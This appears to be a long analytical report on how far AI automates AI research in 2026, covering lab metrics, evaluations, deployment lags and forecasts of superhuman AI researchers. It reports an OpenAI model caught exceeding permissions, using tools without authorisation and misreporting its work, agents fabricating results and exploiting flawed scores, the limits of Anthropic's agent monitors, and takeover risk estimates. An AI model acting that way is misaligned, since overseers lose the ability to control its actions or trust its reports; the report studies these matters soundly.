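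A doubling can occur without the condition being met. Anthropic was also hiring people and adding chips while METR was measuring, and the model holds those inputs fixed. AI's first large contribution to research could also raise the pace once and leave it there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A further speed-up is therefore plausible, but it could come from more chips and staff as well as from better AI. A rising return per point would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop if the growth in staff and chips over the same period were known.

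## How much AI research AI can do without people

AI progress can keep speeding up without more staff only if AI takes over the research work that people still do. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much research work AI already does. The figures rose quickly during the year, but they mostly describe tasks that a person chose and gave to AI, which is narrower than doing research without people.

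### OpenAI's success rates

In November, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

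"Unaided" here means that nobody stepped in while the agent was working. A person still thought of the task, described it and decided what to do with the result. OpenAI explained its general method in September. An AI classifier looked for tasks with a known outcome and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably favours work such as fixing a bug, where success is soon obvious, over work such as choosing a research direction, where success may take months to judge.

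OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October, and it cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If researchers learned which tasks suit agents, the success rate could rise even if the agents hadn't improved. It could also understate the improvement if researchers became more ambitious and handed over harder tasks.

When each task in a research project depends on the last, a moderate success rate per task means a low chance of finishing the project. Suppose a project takes five tasks, and each succeeds or fails independently. Agents that succeed at 46% of tasks would finish about 2% of such projects without help. At 79% they would finish 31%, and at 95% they would finish 77%. Agents that noticed and repaired their own failures would do better. If a person fixed the failed steps, even agents with a 46% success rate could save a lot of time, so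 agents can speed up research a great deal while still far from doing it alone.

In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale them up. The company says that "humans are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

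In a survey described by EconoTimes, the median OpenAI researcher said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep frontier coding agents. If a team does as well with agents and 60% of its people as it would with everyone and no agents, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. That is well below the 3- to 10-fold uplift that fits the evidence from Anthropic. But people may answer such a question badly, and some may have assumed they would still have older agents.

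### What "leads" means at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI does. Claude "led" about 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. The index uses the scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI had proposed in June:

| Level | What AI does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026 |
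|---|---|---|---|
| **5: Autonomous** | The whole task | Little or nothing | None |
| **4: Leads** | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the result | About 26% |
| **3: Collaborates** | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together | About 64% or more |
| **0 to 2: Assists or less** | Some parts of the task, or almost nothing | Do most of the work and review everything | Under 10% |

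The 26% figure therefore measures supervised work. At level 4, a researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run had become unstable, then check on the agent occasionally and approve its fix.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic sorted the tasks into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

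This covers far more of the work than a benchmark could, but Epoch AI calls its scale "quite subjective", and a Claude model that rates Claude's work may share its blind spots. Written records also probably capture coding better than thinking. A researcher who drops a bad idea on the way to work may save weeks of experiments without ever recording the decision.

A scale with so few levels can make steady progress look sudden. If AI is just short of level 4 on a great many tasks, a small improvement will move them all up at once. The jump from under 1% to 26% is good evidence that agents need less step-by-step direction than they did in February. It is much weaker evidence about when they will reach level 5, where the share could stay at zero for a long time or rise just as quickly.

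People also cannot watch everything that the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that an automated monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. These systems screen for dangerous actions and would not catch a badly designed experiment. Anthropic depends on the researcher who approves the result to catch that, and researchers have less time for each result as the number of agents grows.

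*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the jobs, because a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements still needs somebody who can tell what is missing.

### Shadow evaluations

Most of these tasks come from people who already know roughly what they want. Open-ended research often starts with a question and no agreed way to answer it, so an agent's work is hard to grade. Some researchers have sent AI-written papers to peer review, but human reviewers are overworked and often disagree, and AI reviewers have their own problems. A paper can also read well even if nobody ran the experiments as described. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, cites an earlier study in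 which coding agents gave fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces a better test, called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that has not yet been published, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work. The agent can't have learned the answer from its training data, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

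The first trial, published in August, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model, with different scaffolding, failed in the same way.

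Two papers are a very small sample. Agents that can answer half of such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The authors also had their own answers in mind, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better models. The pattern of the failures is more informative than their number. The agents could build and run whatever they decided to build, and experts thought the question they were given was worth asking, so neither weak engineering nor a poor choice of topic explains the result. They seem to have had trouble with other steps, such as deciding which experiments would answer the question and interpreting the results.

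Agents did much better in an experiment that Anthropic published in April. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, costing about $18,000 in compute. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment.

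The most important difference is probably that people had written a scoring rule for Anthropic's problem. An agent could try an idea, check whether its score improved, and try again. But a good score was only part of what Anthropic wanted, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The two studies suggest that agents can already do original research when someone has defined a numerical score for it, but struggle when they have to work out for themselves what would count as an answer.

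### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Patel expects that difference to matter less and less. His main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 it began to solve open problems, first minor ones that few people had attempted, then hundreds of important ones. It solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours.

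Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof, and that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a proof is valuable partly for the theory it leads to. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone understands why they work. A system that could only work through a long list of well-defined problems would be of limited use to mathematicians but very valuable to an AI company.

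This is a good answer to Ord, but the analogy has a weakness, because a new training method may take far more compute to test than a proof takes to check.

Suppose one idea in 50 succeeds and each idea takes $1,000 worth of work to develop. If tests are free, a success costs $50,000 on average. If AI makes the development work 100 times cheaper, that cost falls to $500.

Now suppose that each idea also needs a $1,000 test. A success then costs $100,000, and making the thinking 100 times cheaper only cuts this to $50,500. To reduce it much further, the AI has to pick better ideas or learn more from cheaper tests. If one idea in ten succeeded, for example, the cost would fall to $10,100. Compared with mathematics, AI research therefore benefits far less from persistence and more from good judgement about what to test.

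The checks also differ in how conclusive they are. A proof that passes a proof checker is correct, but a training method that does well in a small test may fail in a large run. It may also raise the score without making the model more useful, as may have happened with Anthropic's supervision experiment. An agent that tries thousands of ideas against an imperfect score will find more ways to exploit the score's flaws.

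The analogy is strong for work with quick and reliable tests, and AI research includes a lot of such work, like the many short runs behind Moshi. Anthropic has each new model make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

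Patel also argues that AI research resembles the mathematics AI does best, in which persistence and wide knowledge lead to results that people have missed. His example is the Transformer, which appeared in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many already saw the value of attention, its central mechanism. A persistent AI with few chips might well have found the Transformer too, though it could easily have missed the value of multi-query attention, which small tests did not reveal.

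How far AI's success in mathematics carries over to AI research depends on how much compute experiments need, which is disputed. If tests that use little compute can identify most of the remaining improvements, Patel's analogy is a good guide, and AI could soon do most of the search. If the important improvements show up only in near-frontier experiments, a lack of chips could still limit AI's research even if it were far better than people at proving theorems.

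### Research taste

Both companies now say that people contribute mainly judgement. Anthropic thinks people are better, for now, at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. These decisions determine how much a laboratory gets from each experiment, so they matter most when compute is scarce.

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

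Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which its researchers had gone wrong, so the result does not mean that Claude has better taste than they do. A colleague new to the problem might also have beaten the original choice more than half the time, but no such comparison is available. With 129 cases, chance could move each percentage by about eight points in either direction. The improvement between models is more meaningful than either figure, because every model faced the same moments. But choosing the next step in an investigation is a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate, and the agents in the shadow evaluations had to make a long series of such choices that fitted together.

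Anthropic also argues that AI could greatly speed up research without acquiring good research taste. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. If people need to supply only 5% of the work, for example, Amdahl's law allows up to a 20-fold speedup. But Anthropic also says this kind of progress depends mostly on how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly it gets results. An AI that makes up for poor taste with more trial and error needs more compute, so this route to automation is the most vulnerable to a compute bottleneck.

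Research taste might also improve with training, as have other abilities that once seemed out of reach. Anthropic gives the example of explaining why a joke is funny. Large companies have records of thousands of past research decisions and their results, and a model could learn from these without new experiments. This would probably work best for routine choices, because decisions about a company's largest training runs are rare and each takes a great deal of compute to check, which leaves few examples to learn from.

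Researchers themselves disagree about what happens once AI reaches this point. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and published the results in March. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were in universities, and the rest were in other companies or non-profit groups. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then more independent, and finally capable of discovery. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages:

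1. AI tools speed up all researchers, but human oversight limits the pace.
2. AI handles parts of the research alone while people set the direction.
3. AI carries out complete research cycles by itself.

Anthropic's August figures fit the second stage, with most of the work at level 3 or 4 and none at level 5. The researchers interviewed agreed on the first two stages but not on the third. Those at universities doubted explosive growth more than those at the leading companies did. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck at the third stage and companies to do all they could to remove them.

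The interviews are better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some of the 25 who accepted were found through recommendations or because they had already written about AI that improves itself. The split between universities and companies is also hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal results, which should make their forecasts better informed, but they also chose to work at companies that are trying to automate research. All 25 spoke a year before OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures. Four mentioned task length as a measure of progress, from the one- or two-hour software tasks of the time to research projects of 40 hours or more. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing about a third of four- to eight-hour tasks without help, a clear advance on one- or two-hour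 tasks but still far from a 40-hour project.

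## From research progress to capability in use

The agents that OpenAI and Anthropic measured work inside the companies that built them. Their discoveries help nobody else until the company has used them to train a model, the model has passed its safety tests and been released, and people have found ways to use it. Deployed capability, meaning what AI systems reliably do for people and organisations outside the laboratory, therefore lags behind research, and the gap can widen when research speeds up.

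### From discovery to measurable effect

Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example. Anthropic attributes the advance behind the model to human research and treats the details as sensitive, according to passages quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. In a passage quoted in *claude mythos preview system card*, Anthropic says its staff came to use the model broadly, often with more permissions and less supervision than earlier models. Outsiders learned about it from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but only selected partners could use it, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The public instead got a newer model, which Anthropic (2026) released in two configurations, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone else.

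| Step | What happened | Delay | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery to trained model | Anthropic keeps the details secret | Not public | Coding, analysis and small tests; large tests and training still need chip time |
| Trained model to internal use | Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour | At least a day | Very little |
| Internal use to limited release | Partners got access on 7 April, for defensive cybersecurity | Six weeks | Running the tests, though people decide on the release |
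| Limited to general release | Fable 5 was available by June | Up to 11 weeks | Building and testing safeguards |
| Release to wide adoption | Still under way | Months to years | Setting up software, but not winning trust or agreeing contracts |
| Adoption to measurable effect | Too early to isolate | Probably years | Analysing the data, but not waiting for it |

A laboratory's early steps can take much longer than its later ones. According to Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get*, on Redwood Research's blog, OpenAI had an early form of its reasoning method, called Q*, by November 2023 but did not release o1, the first model to use it, until September 2024. Once a company decides to widen access, it can do so quickly. OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's own list of releases, GPT-6.1 Sol followed 26 days later with nearly the same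 ability at a fifth of the price, and GPT-6 began to reach all ChatGPT users on 7 October.

A delay in adoption postpones each improvement but does not necessarily make improvements less frequent. If a laboratory finished a better model every month and each took two years to spread, users would still get a better model every month, two years late. But adoption takes effort from the same managers, trainers and inspectors each time. If they need six months to adapt to a new model, they will skip most models, and faster research will make each change bigger but not more frequent.

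Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Yet in a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These findings are compatible because AI revenue started from a small base and the survey covered years when models were much weaker. Revenue also understates AI's benefit, since people value chatbots at much more than they pay for them.

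### Two opposite forecasting errors

Forecasts based on public models start from old information. OpenAI finished the long first stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model. A commenter in *if the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* calculates that remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imply that Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet internally for two to nine months before releasing it.

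Competition has since shortened this lag. Buck guesses that the private information from a job at a leading company is about as useful to someone working on AI safety as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Staff whom Buck asked gave similar answers. The lag could grow again if one company's AI gave it a clear lead in research, because the company would then have less reason to release its best model.

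A constant lag hides more progress when progress is faster. Anthropic's pace before October 2025 was about 15 index points a year, at which a four-month lag hides 5 points. At its later pace of 29 points a year, the same lag hides nearly 10. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points on its own version of the index. People who depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been a further four months behind on average in 2026.

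Forecasts that start from research results overstate what users get. In the first weeks after Mythos Preview arrived, some Anthropic staff credited it with major independent research contributions, but these claims did not hold up. An impressive result may also come from a model that users cannot access yet. 梦瑶 (2026) writes in *OpenAI新模型12万亿参数大怪物曝光* that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but internal tests reportedly caught it exceeding its permissions, using outside tools without authorisation and sometimes misreporting what it had done. Hale (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, that the release had been delayed.

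Some users get new models later than others. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate* (Harvey, 2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a restricted preview in June, which raised the question of who should get powerful models first. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by four companies and found that some models reached the EU and UK late or not at all. Forecasts of research speed should therefore start from the models laboratories use internally, while forecasts of jobs or productivity should start from the models people can buy.

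### Narrow and broad capabilities

The gap could also come from what AI learns to do. Cunningham and colleagues call a capability narrow if it helps improve algorithms, and broad if it raises economic output. They admit that this split is a strong simplification. Software skill, for instance, is useful for both. The distinction matters because the feedback loop between AI and AI research requires only narrow capabilities.

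Algorithms keep accelerating if ε₁, the effect of past progress on new discoveries, and ε₂ε₃, the strength of the feedback loop, add up to more than 1. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

ε₁ + ε₂ε₃ + s > 1

Here s describes how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If s is −0.2, each 1% improvement in algorithms makes broad capabilities 0.2% less responsive to the next improvement.

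If ε₁ is 0.75 and ε₂ε₃ is 0.35, their sum is 1.1 and algorithmic progress accelerates. With s at −0.2, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9, so their growth slows. By the time algorithms were 1,000 times more efficient, a laboratory would see them improving at twice their original rate, while its customers would see broad capabilities growing at half their original rate.

Cunningham and colleagues think such a split is plausible because algorithm designs can often be checked quickly and automatically, whereas much other work cannot. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. They expect a narrow acceleration to bring rapid advances in mathematics, software and perhaps computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields.

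Their best guess is that s is close to zero for capabilities in general, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute. But the index combines benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to mark, so it could miss a growing gap in tasks that are harder to mark. The gap might also close suddenly, for example if an AI that was good only at improving algorithms discovered one that learns new jobs from very few examples.

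### Would a shortage of data keep progress narrow?

Davidson thinks such a discovery is likely. In Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, he accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself. Code is plentiful, but few records show good research taste, so companies might have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

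Davidson expects data to matter less once AI does the research. Better software, by definition, reaches the same capability with less compute and less data, and a laboratory can reuse the same data in many experiments. He still expects data to slow progress, because AI will lack human writing about its new methods and will need data better than people can produce. An AI that replaced the Transformer with its own design might be worse than humans at AI research until it had produced enough material to learn from. It would also have to use scarce compute to produce better examples than companies now get from experts, such as the former investment bankers OpenAI has reportedly paid to build financial models. Davidson would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

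After the explosion, AI would still have to learn thousands of other jobs. Davidson distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can master either game. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet it also works for physics and medicine. If AI found an algorithm that learned from as little data as people need, recording 1,000 people in an occupation for four months would provide more than 300 years of work experience.

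Firms might refuse to share such recordings, because their private knowledge gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson suggests that an AI company could train a separate model for each firm, which the firm's competitors could not use. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

Sceptics had disputed much of this before the essay appeared. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the news outlet Transformer, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that much of the data needed even for AI research does not exist. It is in people's heads, or would come from studies nobody has run. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. In his scenario, AI would need months of recordings before it could start learning from them, and the first attempt would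 fail. He argues that such delays could together add several years to a takeoff.

Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says that a shortage of human experts already limits the work. For example, to train models to resist attacks, the company needs people who are very good at attacking them, and few are available to hire. Patel expects AI to need enormous numbers of expert examples in every field. Artificial data may not fill the gap, because a model cannot accurately simulate a messy workplace it does not understand.

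Reed's objection is strongest for the period before AI can do AI research, when Davidson already expects data to be a problem. They disagree more about whether an algorithm developed in a data centre could learn unfamiliar jobs from a few examples. Humans can learn this way, so it is possible, but that doesn't tell us how long AI would take to match them. Companies could test the idea before any explosion. They could develop a learning method on coding and mathematics, then count how many examples it needs to master an obscure accounting program. Davidson's one-year estimate would look much more plausible if it needed few, and the sceptics' estimate of a delay of five to 20 years or more would look much more plausible if it needed many.

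### Right once and right every time

Research can often use an unreliable AI. If a model solves a problem in half its attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one solution 99.9% of the time, and a proof checker can pick it out. A clinic that used an equally unreliable model for ten patients would get all ten right only 0.1% of the time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and the Google researchers gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly, four times each, was 85.8%.

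If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right about 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Users can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong, but inconsistent results are harder to plan for because a successful trial does not guarantee that the next attempt will work.

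Models with similar accuracy differed much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when every answer in a group had to be right. More reasoning helped mainly with text. It raised one Gemini model's consistency from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

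The exam does not show that models are less reliable than people. Individual volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, which was below the best models' scores, and nobody tested whether they would give the same answers again. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates do not apply to everyday requests. But in the wider set of trial questions, people did best on images, the type of question models did worst on. Procedures designed to catch human mistakes may therefore miss those of AI.

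Kelly and colleagues cite a study of AI agents in which consistency improved more slowly than accuracy. If that continues, research with automatic checks on its results will benefit from new models sooner than work in which someone has to trust each answer.

### Adoption at the speed of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as institutions can change. In one example, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. It could learn that quickly because a lost game did no harm and the next could begin at once. Developers of self-driving cars took a similar approach but have needed decades, because safety and practical limits restrict how quickly each version can learn on real roads.

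Better AI cannot remove every delay of this kind. Even Amodei, who expects very fast progress, accepts that some experiments have to run one after another. A trial to find out which medicines slow ageing might take 60 years. Davidson also acknowledges that employees may resist being replaced, that laws may restrict the use of customer data, and that firms are often slow to change. He expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, because once one firm in an industry adopts AI, its rivals can hardly avoid doing the same. That argument is weaker for courts, schools and public hospitals, which face less competition.

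An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would not have to wait for adoption elsewhere. The laboratory is the first user of its own systems, can see where its agents fail, and can change its working methods within days. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore good evidence against sudden economic change, but weak evidence against rapid progress in research.

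The reply is less convincing if research needs a growing supply of chips. Customers' spending helps pay for them, and the investors who still finance much of AI companies' spending expect revenue later. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small obstacles to releasing and using models could then slow research. Public opposition can also limit the supply directly. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Adoption therefore matters more to forecasters who think compute tightly limits research than to those who think better software is enough.

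### Capability overhang

Slow adoption can leave a "capability overhang", meaning that existing models have useful abilities that people are not yet using. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, models could already hold a conversation, but few people had tried talking to one until OpenAI offered a simple way to do it. ChatGPT's success surprised even its developers and people who had already used similar chatbots.

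Some of a model's ability goes unused only because of the settings people choose. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score was 35% when it reasoned briefly and 68% when it reasoned at length. Someone who used only the faster, cheaper setting would underestimate the model. Better scaffolding, access to a firm's documents and changes in how people divide their work can bring out further abilities without a new training run.

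A capability overhang usually shrinks gradually as users learn, firms reorganise and regulators give permission, whereas a hardware overhang could produce a sudden jump when a laboratory finishes a new model. Using up either overhang takes chips from the same supply. If firms used existing models much more, the extra inference would leave less compute for a laboratory to divert to AI researchers. In a chip shortage, a capability overhang could persist simply because firms lacked the computing power to use existing models more.

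The executives who saw no effect from AI may have had a capability overhang, with models that could do more than their firms got from them, or the models may not have been reliable enough for their work. Researchers could test which by choosing some of these firms at random, helping them copy the methods of a firm that gets good results from the same model, and comparing their output with that of the rest. If the firms that got help produced more, their models were already capable of raising output.

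## What forecasters expect for the next few years, and why they differ

A laboratory can use a new AI researcher long before anyone else adopts it, so forecasts of automated research leave out most delays in deployment. Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. The AI Futures Project made one of the largest changes. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A SAR is AI so capable that a company would rather have it working alone than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

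### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats AI research as a mixture of coding and research taste, and simulates three stages:

1. AI takes over all of a company's coding. The group calls such a system an Automated Coder.
2. AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, which makes it a SAR.
3. AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

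A shortage of experiment compute limits the benefit of better coding. The model combines the two in a CES function, with ρ at about −0.155 in the median case, which is within the range of −0.2 to 0 that Davidson considers most likely.

Research taste works differently, because it multiplies whatever the experiments produce:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

If a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and better research taste doubles what it learns from each, it learns as much as it would have from 200. A shortage of chips does not limit this gain, though the model does cap taste.

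The model can therefore produce an explosion from better taste alone, without extra chips or coding, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This happened in 38% of simulations using Eli Lifland's estimates. In the median case, each doubling of research speed from taste alone took 20% longer than the last, so further acceleration required more compute or better coding. Some simulations went from a SAR to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration faded until the company had more chips.

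The forecast depends crucially on how quickly AI's taste improves, but there is little data on this. The group estimated the rate from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures, and acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses. Compute sceptics could accept the model's structure and still reject the forecast, because they think there is a limit to how much even an excellent researcher can learn from each experiment.

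### Six routes to a date

From METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. They then estimated the date of a SAR in six ways:

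| Method | Date for a SAR | Does it include further speed-up from automation? | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | Yes | The model had considered this speed-up very unlikely |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 | No | Taste is hard to measure |
| Extrapolation of research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | Partly, since each point brings a growing gain | The December date relies on self-reports; the July date assumes almost no automation a year ago |
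| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | No | The ratings are subjective |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Yes | It assumes that a software intelligence explosion happens |
| Exponential extrapolation of labour uplift | Mid-2028 | No | It relies on self-reports |

The mid-2028 forecast could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out further automation, which pushes the date too late if AI keeps speeding up research. It also relies on self-reports, which probably pushes the date too early, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

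The February date depends on how good AI's research taste already is. In the median simulation that passed the filter, AI had matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. The AI Futures Project had some evidence for this in August, when Opus 5 matched human experts in P-Zero Research's early results on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But in that month's shadow evaluations, agents failed on open-ended questions. The date also moved later when Lifland and colleagues kept only simulations with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because AI's contribution tended to grow more slowly in those.

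Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they are not independent. Anthropic supplied the automation levels, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration determines which simulations pass the filter. If progress at Anthropic is unusual, or METR overestimated it, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

### Forecasts of different events

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that people who discuss AI timelines often have different events in mind, such as the first AI that can take over AI research or the point after which people can no longer change course. Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

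In May, six months before METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance in *Automating AI Research* that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people. He bases this on public benchmarks, including one that tests how well AI can train small models for particular tasks. The best systems scored 25% to 28% on it in April, compared with 51% for models trained by people. The milestone Clark forecasts is easier to reach than a SAR, since an AI might build its successor more slowly than human researchers would. He thinks an uncreative AI could build its successor, though it would make slower progress.

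Cotra makes what she calls a naive extrapolation from METR's finding. If AI already makes researchers about ten times faster and each better model speeds them up further, the gains would compound and superintelligence would arrive within a year.

Early in 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. He now expects it by 2030, mainly because AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics, with METR's report as supporting evidence.

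Paul Christiano, whose 2018 definition of a slow takeoff is still in use, now thinks very rapid progress could be close. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that within a year superintelligence could be powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down. He puts the chance that AI will actually take over next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). If both estimates cover the same period, he expects a takeover in about three in ten of the cases where AI is powerful enough.

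Ege Erdil, one of the compute sceptics, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Both estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would make AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. They thought the difference was fairly small and agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

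| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Assumption about compute or pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Companies keep scaling up, though frontier models are harder to automate because they cost more |
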